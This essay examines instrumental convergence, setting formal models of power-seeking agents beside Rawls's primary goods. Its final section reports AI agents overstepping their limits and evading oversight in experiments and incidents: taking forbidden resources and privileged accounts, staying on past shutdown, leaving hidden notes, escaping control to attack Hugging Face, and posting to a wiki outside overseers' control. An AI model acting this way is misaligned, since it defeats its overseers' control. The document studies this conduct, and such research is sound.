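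Information and survival come close to meeting this standard. Tarsney notes that free information never shrinks an agent's set of lotteries, because the agent could act as if it had learned nothing. An agent that stays alive can usually match what would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing. Similarly, an agent with more of every good can match one with less, provided that it can throw away what it doesn't need. Three power stations and three chip factories therefore beat one of each. But nobody can rank three power stations and one chip factory against one power station and three chip factories without more information. Philosophers who compare people's holdings of all-purpose goods have the same difficulty, which they call the index problem.

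### One pool of resources

An older model seems to give a much stronger result. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) conclude that, under very general assumptions, rational agents will tend to seize all available resources.

One formal model divides the universe into regions. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones, which go back into a common pool. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions, and it may not care about some regions.

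An agent may have reason to act in a region even if it doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a cheap lunch if it returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually generate more energy than went into them. If such a plan is available and fits with an otherwise optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy involves acting in the region. If the resources gained would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves acting there. That stronger conclusion still holds when the agent cares about the region, as long as the gains elsewhere outweigh anything it could lose there.

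Their example is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which scrambles it forever and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of ten bits each, and the agent cares about only the first, which starts as all 0s. Without touching the second region, it can burn five bits in the first and turn the other five into 1s. If it burns all ten bits in the second region instead, it can turn all ten bits in the first into 1s.

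The agent's reason to take energy from regions it doesn't care about depends mostly on that energy working equally well in every other region. If energy couldn't leave the region where the agent collected it, the agent would have no reason to touch a region it didn't care about. Suppose energy could leave, but reaching the other region took four units and some of the ten units collected there were lost on the way back. The agent would gain energy only if more than 40% of the ten units survived. The aerospace equipment in the auctions Ramey and Shapiro studied sold for 28% of its replacement cost. If the ten units kept that share of their value, the agent would use four units to get back 2.8, so it would leave the region alone.

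The theorems allow for this, because they apply only to plans that return at least the resources they use and yield something useful elsewhere. Whether real resources meet those conditions is an empirical question. If they do, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious.

They argue that the Earth meets the conditions. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things and their remains, so it would be surprising if stripping it didn't yield more energy than it used. This is plausible for energy, which is about as general as a resource can be, but it gives less reason to think an agent would want the machines and buildings in the region. The Bit Universe also can't be used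 to test whether a goal-neutral bundle exists, because energy is its only resource.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results are about trade-offs, and that designers could make an agent give high weight to the region where humans live. In the Bit Universe, if the agent valued each 1 in the second region twice as much as each 1 in the first, and the second region also started with all 0s, it would burn its own ten bits to turn all ten bits there into 1s, so resources would flow into the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent still wouldn't leave the region alone. It would rearrange it to suit its own values, which would probably differ from the inhabitants'. Both sides could be right, and in either case the agent would begin by collecting energy.

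### What random desires favour

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with a random goal but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign each possible world a number for how well that world satisfies Sia. An observer who doesn't know these desires expects every world to satisfy Sia equally well on average, thinks a surprisingly high number is as likely as an equally surprising low one, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. Under these conditions, whichever two acts Sia has to choose between, each is equally likely to be the better one for it.

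With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and two others each give even chances of two worlds of their own. If the values Sia places on worlds are drawn at random from a normal distribution, she chooses the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging two random values makes an extreme result less likely, so an act with two possible outcomes is less likely to be the best. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance, and suspects that improving one's own intelligence leaves more.

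There are two other biases. Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either choose between two prizes later or adopt new desires that will make it pick the first prize. If its desires for the three possible results are independent and have the same distribution, it keeps its present desires two-thirds of the time. (In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

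Sia also favours acts that allow more choices later. If it sees five prizes one at a time and can take only one, it turns down the first prize 80% of the time, because one of the other four is probably better. But this preference doesn't necessarily lead Sia to gather resources or stay alive. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so a random Sia will often play.

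Gallow and Tarsney both assume expected utility, but they disagree about resources, mainly because they count outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, a world rich in paperclips is the same outcome whichever factory produced it. Gallow argues that real agents can care about how they reach a result. For example, an agent calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to collect atoms. If so, paperclips from the large factory and paperclips from the small factory are different outcomes. The large factory then no longer offers everything the small one does, and each choice is uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires.

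Tarsney concedes that preferences about one's own actions would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent's goal, the agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so Tarsney suspects that a random agent would still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

Gallow's independence condition is easier to question. Suppose an agent can make one unit of paperclips, proofs or orchids now, or grow first and make two units of any one of them later. If Sia's desires for these six possible worlds are independent, it is as likely to prefer one unit of paperclips to two as the reverse, so it grows first only half the time. If every agent prefers two units of its favourite product to one, they all grow first. For goals like making paperclips or proofs, wanting more seems a much better assumption than independence. Gallow could reply that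 the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify this assumption, and Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips doesn't fit it. The observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent values quantity, even without knowing which product it wants.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

Gallow and Thorstad both object to inferring that an agent will pursue a resource because it would be useful. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines. Goal Realization is the claim that having certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't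 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

One could answer that these scruples are themselves goals, and that an agent without them would rob the bank. Thorstad responds that somebody has to show that AI agents will lack them. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weaker evidence than its behaviour when it has something to gain.

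For most purchases, the only reason an agent wouldn't pursue a useful resource is that it would have to give up something else. The paperclip agent can buy a power station without robbing anyone, but it then can't spend that money on other things. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on the agent's goal and on what it already owns. Goal Realization leaves out this trade-off. A turnpike plan includes it, since steel used for a power station can't be used for anything else. A turnpike theorem describes the best plan after accounting for all such trade-offs, so it is a claim about what the planners it covers would pursue.

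Thorstad also objects to arguments that count options. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in many simple environments most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of counting implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as more or less the same, we can't predict what it will do from the number of states, and the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Gallow and Tarsney also differ in how finely they divide outcomes.

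### From a partial ranking to a turnpike

An economy's technology can settle comparisons that a goal-free ranking leaves open. In the two-good economy, suppose an agent can start with either of two stocks. Stock X has 3 units of energy equipment and 2 of computing equipment, and stock Y has 1.5 and 3, so neither has more of both. If only one period is left, the paperclip agent prefers X, because it can make 6 paperclips from X and 3 from Y. The proof agent prefers Y, because it can make 4 proofs from X and 6 from Y.

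With two periods, both agents should choose Y, which gives the paperclip agent 13.0 paperclips instead of 8.7 and the proof agent 13.6 proofs instead of 10.5. They also agree over any longer horizon, and the advantage of Y settles at 50% for both. It settles there because X contains only enough computing equipment for a stock of $(1,2)$ in turnpike proportions, while Y is a stock of $(1.5,3)$ in the same proportions. Over a long horizon, agents that want different final products will rank any two stocks in this economy by the size of the largest stock in turnpike proportions that each contains.

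This doesn't contradict Tarsney's fifth proposition, because it relies on much stronger assumptions. The observer knows the recipes, and every agent wants to end up with as much as possible of some product. The score wouldn't work for an agent that wanted 32 paperclips and could make them from either stock, or for one that wanted orchids, which equipment can't make.

The score also depends on the agents being unable to trade. If they could exchange the two kinds of equipment one for one, X would be worth 5 and Y 4.5, so every agent would choose X, as we would expect from Fisher's separation theorem. A market and a long horizon can each give a complete ranking without reference to the goal, but the two rankings may differ.

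Tarsney's rankings don't require a market. They apply whether an agent has one period left or fifty, and to goals that no turnpike theorem covers. But they don't show how many power stations an agent would want for each chip factory. The turnpike does give that ratio, as long as the deadline is far enough away.

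## What happened when philosophers listed goods that everyone wants?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls needed a way to compare people's holdings without knowing what they wanted in life. He imagined people agreeing on principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own talents, social position or conception of the good, Rawls's term for a person's view of what makes life worthwhile. Someone who might turn out to be either a monk or a banker can't choose the principles that suit bankers. That person has a basis for choosing principles only if there are things that monks and bankers both want.

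Rawls called such things primary goods and described them as things a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list consists of rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. He counted health and intelligence as natural primary goods, which society influences but doesn't directly hand out.

The list also lets people apply the principles once they have chosen them. The first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged, a condition Rawls called the difference principle. Rawls identified the least advantaged by comparing people's shares of primary goods, so he did not need to measure anyone's happiness.

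In 1971 Rawls claimed that primary goods are necessary for every plan of life and that people can generally count on more success if they have more of them. These claims involve only the weaker senses of neutrality, that the goods are necessary and that they are useful. He never claimed that monks and bankers want income and authority in the same proportions. He also saw that some people might not want a larger share, such as for religious reasons, but answered that nobody has to accept one.

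### Plans of life that money serves badly

Adina Schwartz (1973), in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods*, objected on behalf of a socialist who believes that the good life consists of worthwhile work among equals, and that wanting to get richer spoils it. People behind the veil prefer more wealth to less, so they choose principles that provide it. Schwartz argued that this would help to create a society in which people generally want more wealth, which would be bad for the socialist. The socialist can give away her own pay rise, but that doesn't change what her neighbours care about.

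The argument is weak where it moves from Rawls's principles to the society they would produce. The principles raise the income of the poorest, but they don't require anyone to admire wealth, and Rawls held that a liberal form of socialism might satisfy them as well as private ownership would. Even so, the example shows that a good can be harmless to its owner but harmful when everyone has more of it. It therefore counts against the usefulness of wealth across a whole society, but not of the socialist's own share.

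In his 1973 review "Rawls on Justice", Thomas Nagel made a more modest objection that is harder to answer. He argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for every conception of the good, because they suit individual plans better than plans that need a particular kind of society. A mountaineer can use income to buy ropes and train tickets without anyone else's agreement. Someone whose ideal is a village where everyone farms common land and keeps the same holy days can use income to buy a plough, but not to find neighbours who share that ideal. Freedom of movement, another primary good, also lets the villagers' children leave.

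Nagel's objection defeats the claim that money and liberty are equally useful to everyone, but the villager still has some use for both. An extra $1,000 would advance the mountaineer's plan further than the villager's. If they could trade one primary good for another, the two would probably also spend equal budgets differently, since the villager would give up a good deal of income for secure rights to the land.

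### The index problem

If one set of institutions gives the poorest group more of every primary good than another set does, everyone behind the veil can agree on it, whatever their plans turn out to be. Wolff (2022) explains in *The Indexing Problem* that the difficulty comes when one option offers more opportunity but less wealth, or more income but less power. To compare such options, Rawls needed an index, a single number that combines the goods, which requires giving each good a weight.

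Let $m$ be a group's income and $a$ its authority at work, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and let $w$ be the weight on income. A simple index is

$$I=w\,m+(1-w)\,a .$$

Suppose the first set of institutions gives the least advantaged an income of 40 and authority of 20, and the second gives them 30 and 35. The first set has the higher index if $w$, the weight on income, is above 0.6. A person who wants quiet evenings with books might set $w$ at 0.8, and one who hopes to help run a workshop might set it at 0.3, so they disagree about which institutions are better for the least advantaged.

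The weights can also determine which group is the least advantaged. If clerks have an income of 20 and an authority of 40, and plumbers have 40 and 20, the clerks are worse off when income has more than half the weight, and the plumbers are worse off when it has less.

Rawls knew about the problem in 1971 and tried to reduce it. Liberties and fair opportunity come first in his theory, so nobody has to weigh them against money. That leaves mainly authority and income to weigh. He thought people with little of one usually have little of the other, in which case the least advantaged are easy to identify without weights. To choose between packages of goods for them, he proposed asking which one a representative member of the group would rationally prefer, and he admitted that the answer would rely partly on intuition.

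But the members of a group don't share one plan of life, so there has to be some way of deciding what a representative member prefers. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) concluded in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that combining two or more primary goods is in principle as difficult as comparing people's satisfaction, which Rawls had wanted to avoid. He added that if Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians, who want to maximise total satisfaction, could do the same.

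Arrow's argument defeats the claim that the list of primary goods gives a complete ranking by itself, but not the claim that the goods are useful, since a group with more of both income and authority has a higher index under any positive weights. In the two-good economy, the recipes determined the weights through the supporting prices. Income and authority have no such recipes, because giving a clerk more say over the office doesn't use up a fixed quantity of wages. Their weights have to come from what people want or from some further principle.

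In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), Allan Gibbard instead dropped the index. He judged that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing one, and proposed a version of the difference principle that uses only a partial ordering of people's prospects. Like the goal-free rankings of Blackwell and Tarsney, a partial ordering can leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

### The same goods in different hands

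The objections so far are about people with different aims. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) raised a problem that remains when the aims are identical. To use invented figures, suppose two people each have $60 a week and want only to spend it on visiting friends. One takes the bus for $3 a visit and can make twenty visits. The other uses a wheelchair and can't board the bus because it has steps, so each visit takes a $15 taxi ride and the money covers only four. Judged by income, the two are equally well off, and the difference principle gives the wheelchair user nothing extra for the disability.

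Rawls had warned that hard cases can distract our moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also denied that such cases are rare, since people need different amounts of food, clothing and care depending on their health, body size, climate and working conditions. Sen called Rawls's approach "fetishism" because it treats goods as the advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person.

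Sen also rejected going back to measuring satisfaction. The wheelchair user may have a cheerful temperament and modest hopes and be as contented as anyone else, but would still have a claim to be able to get around. Sen proposed comparing basic capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do, such as move about, eat adequately and take part in community life.

Both people in the example want more money, so the conversion objection doesn't count against usefulness either. It shows that equal amounts can be unequally useful even to people with the same goal. Some kinds of disadvantage also change the proportions in which people want goods, but others may not. Someone who got a third less out of every good would need more of everything but might still divide a budget as others do. But the wheelchair user's disadvantage is concentrated in transport, so a bus with a ramp is worth far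 more to them, relative to other things, than it is to their friend.

Sen acknowledged that his alternative also has an index problem. Somebody has to decide how to weigh moving about against eating well, and Sen thought the weights would depend partly on a society's conventions. So his objection gives no reason to think that capabilities are easier to combine than primary goods.

### A list for citizens

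Rawls came to see his original account of primary goods as a serious weakness. In a preface he wrote in 1990 for the revised edition, he explained that it left unclear whether something was a primary good because of facts about human psychology alone, or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He decided that it depended on the ideal as well.

*Social Unity and Primary Goods* (Rawls, 1982) gives the fuller statement. It starts from citizens who have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice, which lets them cooperate on fair terms, and the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Citizens have a highest-order interest in developing and using both powers, whatever their particular aims, and primary goods are what they need for that.

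The list is almost the same as before, but most of the reasons for it are new. Citizens need freedom of thought to work out and reconsider what they value. They need a free choice of occupation partly so that they can act on a change of mind, and access to responsible positions gives them room to use their ability to govern themselves. They need the social conditions for self-respect to pursue their aims with confidence. The reason for including income and wealth is nearly the same as in 1971. They have exchange value, so they help with a wide range of ends.

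Rawls now denied that anyone could find the primary goods by surveying people's aims and asking which means those aims share. He wrote that there "may be few if any" ends that people generally have in common. He also did not think it possible or desirable to help everyone pursue every end, since some people want to oppress others.

A footnote to the essay sets out the change in symbols. Let $x$ be a list of a person's goods, rights and opportunities, and $y$ everything about the person that might affect their satisfaction, including abilities and final ends. A utilitarian who wants to compare people needs a function of both,

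$$W=u(x,\,y).$$

Rawls's index for person $i$ is instead

$$g=f(x_i,\,\bar p),$$

where $\bar p$ describes only what all citizens have in common as free and equal people who cooperate throughout their lives. Since $\bar p$ is the same for everybody, two people with the same goods have the same index, and their goals can't affect it.

This answers Arrow in principle. The weights can come from the interests that citizens share, which explain why liberty ranks above income. But Rawls did not supply the function $f$. For most of the essay he used what he called the simplest form of the difference principle, which covers only income and wealth, and he acknowledged that this avoids the index problem. A full set of weights would have to wait until a particular society had more information about its circumstances.

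Arrow had also imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is miserable without fine claret and plovers' eggs. With the same income, they count as equally well off on Rawls's measure. Rawls accepted this result because he thought citizens can adjust their tastes to the income they can reasonably expect, and that it would be unfair to give less to those who had done so in order to pay for the expensive tastes of others. That seems a good answer about claret, but it doesn't apply to Sen's wheelchair user, whose disadvantage doesn't come from a taste that could be revised.

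With this revision, Rawls conceded a lot to Schwartz and Nagel. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he kept the new account and said outright that just institutions can't be neutral in their effects, because they inevitably help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them. He asked only that institutions not be designed to favour a particular way of life. On this view, the villager whose children leave has described a real loss but not an injustice.

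It also means we can no longer infer from the list what a particular person will try to get. A nun who is certain of her vocation may have no wish to protect her ability to abandon it. She would have been a counterexample, or at least an awkward case, for the 1971 claim that every plan needs the goods on the list. Under the 1982 account, she is entitled to freedom of conscience because she is a citizen, whether or not she wants it. Rawls still expected the same goods to help with a wide range of aims, but his argument no longer rested on that expectation alone.

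### Keeping goods as the measure

The revised account still had to deal with illness and disability. In the 1982 essay, Rawls set aside special medical needs by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He conceded that the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned if it couldn't handle even ordinary medical needs. He also conceded that Sen's capabilities might be an essential addition for harder cases.

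By 1993 he had a more definite proposal. Differences above the minimum that a person needs to cooperate fully in society call for fair opportunity rather than a different measure. When illness or accident puts people below that minimum, legislators who know how common such misfortunes are and what treatment costs should provide care aimed at restoring them. This makes the measure more flexible than Sen's example suggests, but it offers less to someone whom no treatment can bring back to the minimum.

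Norman Daniels had already shown, in *Just Health Care* (1985), how a good on the original list could cover medical care. Disease and disability reduce the range of lives open to a person, so a society that owes its members fair equality of opportunity owes them care. Thomas Pogge argued in "Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?" (2002) that defenders of a resource measure can also criticise how institutions are designed. A town that builds its buses only for people who can climb steps has designed a shared resource around some citizens' needs and neglected others'. On this view the wheelchair user's complaint is about the buses, and nobody has to rank the two friends' bodies as better and worse.

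Rawls also had a practical reason for measuring goods. People with opposed views of life need a standard they can apply in public. Income is hard to measure well, but citizens can in principle settle who has more of it, and they can see whether the law protects freedom of conscience. It is harder to establish what a stranger is able to do. Sen replied in "Justice: Means versus Freedoms" (1990) that a measure of the means misses the freedom people get from them. Two citizens may both have the moral powers Rawls described and hold identical goods, yet have very different freedom to pursue their aims.

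The defences work best where institutions can remove the difference, as with the buses. Arrow's medical example is harder for them. He described a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 a year of treatment, in 1973 prices, to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. Daniels's approach can justify paying for it without asking what the patient wants from life, but it gives the patient more resources than a healthy citizen receives, and in a different mix.

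## Do AI agents with different goals acquire the same resources?

Rawls chose not to identify primary goods by surveying what people want. With AI agents, researchers can do better than a survey, because they can run an experiment that is impossible with people. They can start a hundred copies of the same model in identical environments, give each a different goal, and record what each one acquires to see how similar their holdings are.

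Several experiments come close to testing this, but none combines identical surroundings, different goals and a record of what the agents acquire.

### A test that varies the goal

The test environment should contain several resources that help produce one another, as the two kinds of equipment did in the two-good economy. Otherwise, no common set of resources would be worth building up, and each agent should buy only what its goal requires. Each agent should also have its own copy of the environment, because competition alone may lead agents that share one to acquire different resources.

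We can measure the overlap between two agents' holdings by adding up, across resources, the smaller of their two shares. For the two agents that split 100 units between compute and steel, one 20 to 80 and the other 90 to 10, the overlap is 20% plus 10%, or 30%. In the two-good economy with ten periods, the best plans of the paperclip agent and the proof agent overlap by at least 97%, measured by value, until the end of the seventh period. The overlap is 87% after the eighth and 33% after the ninth.

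Real agents with the same goal would not always acquire exactly the same resources, so the researcher would also need to measure the overlap between them. If the average overlap were 80% both for pairs with the same goal and for pairs with different goals, the goals would have made no visible difference. If it were only 45% for pairs with different goals, the goals would matter a lot.

A high overlap could also come from habit. Language models learn from human writing, in which most ambitious characters want money, so a model might collect money without working out whether it helps. To check, the researcher could change the recipes. If computing equipment took fewer inputs to make, the turnpike would move, and agents that reasoned about growth would change their holdings to match. The researcher could also add a useless resource, which only an agent acting from habit would hoard.

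Turnpike theory also predicts that agents with different final products will acquire the same resources for a larger share of a longer plan, unless their goals are like the 32 paperclips or the orchids.

### Can models obtain money and compute?

An agent that can't open an account won't hold much money, whatever its goal is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures some of the relevant skills with RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself onto new computers. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

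According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute, but worse at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. The tasks are simplified, so a model that passes might still fail in the real world, though models have improved since these tests.

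RepliBench instructs models to obtain these things, so it measures ability. AISI found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves spontaneously.

### Taking more than the task needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tried to measure what AI agents acquire without being told to. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and compared what each agent acquired with the minimum its task required. Each model did the same ten tasks ten times under each of four versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,800 completed tasks.

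An AI judge flagged 51 of these for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started later tasks in the queue without being asked, which looks more like confusion than strategy. The average scores were 0.9% for acquiring unnecessary resources and 2.4% for changing the system unnecessarily.

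The ten tasks are different assignments in one environment, which is close to what a test of neutrality needs. But Azarm and colleagues compared models and types of misbehaviour, and did not compare what a model acquired on different tasks. Each task also allowed at most 25 turns, which they acknowledge may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear. Turnpike theory supports this concern, since an agent with a few minutes to configure a server has no reason to build up general resources.

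It is also easier to define "more than the task needs" for short tasks than for long ones. The paperclip agent spends years building computing equipment so that it can make more paperclips later. A judge who looked only at the paperclip recipe would flag this sensible plan as taking more than the task needs.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy forbade in most versions. In one task, a team is running out of cloud credits and the agent can take some from another team. In another, the agent can submit a job to a GPU cluster under an account with more privileges than its own. In others, it can keep a computer running past its shutdown time or leave hidden notes for a later session.

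The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the standard version, and in 37 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

When the policy allowed the shortcut, agents used it in 17 of 210 runs where it helped with the job, and once where it was useless. This is decent evidence that these agents mostly acquired things because doing so helped, rather than out of habit.

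The experiment provides much less evidence about whether different goals lead to the same resources. The jobs had different goals, but each also had its own environment, where the researchers had chosen what the agent could take. An agent short of credits could take credits, and one short of GPU time could take a better account. The amounts were also modest. In one example, a model called GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500, whereas an agent building up a general stock would have wanted more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that showing an action was useful for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

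Other tests found similarly low rates. Elstner, summarising work with Mia Hopman and others, describes four realistic settings in which agents could scheme to acquire resources, preserve themselves or protect their goals. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was close to zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 3% in one setting. Prompts written to make the agents more goal-directed could raise the rate greatly, but instructions from real products rarely did. A test that varied goals would therefore have to keep the rest of the prompt the same, or it might measure how forcefully the researcher had stated each goal.

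### What models write about power

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues, has 76 tasks that invite a model to behave as instrumental convergence predicts. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. Another AI model judges whether each answer shows such behaviour.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They studied the effect of rewarding a model during training for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Before this training, and before any training on people's preferences between answers, the model gave 19 of the 76 answers that counted as instrumental. The number rose to 35 early in the training with checkable answers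 and fell to 9 by the end.

The peak is doubtful, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that point, little better than chance. The fall is more credible, because they agreed on 88% at the end. The fall is evidence against the simple idea that optimising a model harder for any goal makes it seek power more. But the benchmark scores text, and none of its six categories is about gathering money or compute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out more broadly that experiments on power-seeking often measure whether a model evades human control or resists shutdown. A model could do either without acquiring anything.

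### Communities of agents

Simulated communities allow resource acquisition to be observed more directly. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials in which two agents were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. GPT-4o's rates seem to represent five of six trials and one of six, so they are imprecise, but the framing may have mattered more than the need for energy.

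In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied what agents cared about while keeping the environment the same. They simulated a community of 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that chose each day which of three factories to work in. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The researchers prompted the agents to hold, or not to hold, one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, tradition or power.

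The agents' values changed how they obtained resources and how evenly they shared them. Agents that valued power produced slightly more, but they cooperated less and betrayed one another more often. When all the agents valued tradition, they shared cash more equally, and an equality score rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Without benevolence or security among the agents' values, the population soon collapsed.

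So assigned values can change what agents hold even when their surroundings are identical. This experiment couldn't show whether they also change the mix of resources, because there was only one kind. Resources were also scarce by design. The factories could together produce at most 25 units a day, and the 25 residents needed about 25, so at the start there was never enough for everyone. The agents had much more reason to compete for today's output than to build up stocks for later. Power is also an awkward value to test here, since Schwartz defines it partly as control over resources. An agent that values power wants resources as part of its final goal, like a paperclip agent that wants paperclips.

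Agents with the same goal can also end up with different resources. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews simulations in which agents run competing firms, each seeking its own profit. In some, the agents tacitly colluded and divided the market between them. Two firms that keep to separate parts of a market may need different equipment even though both want only profit. Many of these simulations have just two agents and fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about larger economies.

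### What agents took in real incidents

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had caught an agent called ROME trying, without instructions, to mine cryptocurrency during training. The agent was diverting compute to turn it into money.

This may not be a case of instrumental convergence, although it looks like one, because it isn't clear that the money would have served the agent's goal. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards an agent for good results, and says the agent was pursuing a high score. It is hard to see how coins would raise its score on a task in a sandbox. If they couldn't, the agent had learned a habit that didn't help with its task,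 much like an agent that hoards the useless resource in the proposed test.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a blog post by a verification engineer, adds that the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems during a test of their hacking abilities. In such a test, access to other computers is close to being the assigned goal, so the break-in is weak evidence about whether an agent with a different goal would seek that access.

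Another OpenAI report describes a model that misbehaved while trying to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The two agents had different goals, but they were also different models in different environments, so comparing the incidents can't replace an experiment.

OpenAI's agents also wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts on an old German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. This gave the agents a place to write that OpenAI didn't control, which could help with almost any long task if they used it to keep notes or pass messages to other agents. Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists don't mention storage, though matter and space would cover it in a very broad sense.

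Published incidents can't show how common any of this is, because companies decide what to disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from documents that Anthropic published with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably reflects which companies publish incidents more than whose agents misbehave. Many of the public accounts also give so little detail that it is often hard to tell what an agent gained or why.

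### Do access rights belong on the list?

The usual list of convergent resources includes matter, energy and compute but not passwords, accounts or permissions. Yet agents in these experiments and incidents often acquired such access, partly because AI agents can't legally own chips or money, so they use resources through someone else's account.

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) studied access to work in simulated worlds of six agents that lasted up to 25 days. Agents lost energy every day, dropped out when they had none left, and could earn more only by solving security puzzles. There were three puzzles a day. In some worlds, the agents elected one of themselves to decide who could work on the puzzles. In others, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the work at random. Energy and work were distributed less equally when the winner controlled the assignments, and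 the elected agents gave themselves more of the work.

In four further worlds, the agents' energy balances no longer affected anything. Agents transferred energy to each other only once, versus 41 times in comparable worlds. But they kept competing for work, making 36 promises of access to puzzles and trading votes for access five times.

Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents shifted from keeping one another going to controlling scarce work. That describes what happened, but it doesn't show that access to the work was useful to the agents. The only reward for solving puzzles was still energy, which they no longer needed. They may have cared about solving puzzles or having a high energy balance, or they may have kept competing out of habit.

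Access rights are useful to agents with many different goals. An administrator's account on a server helps both an agent that wants to run proofs and one that wants to design wire mills. But access rights fit badly into a bundle with fixed proportions. One account can control ten servers or ten thousand, so there is no meaningful ratio of accounts to chip factories. An agent can easily copy a password, and the owner can make every copy useless by changing it. Many credentials also work on only one system, so they are hard to put to other uses unless that system is general-purpose.

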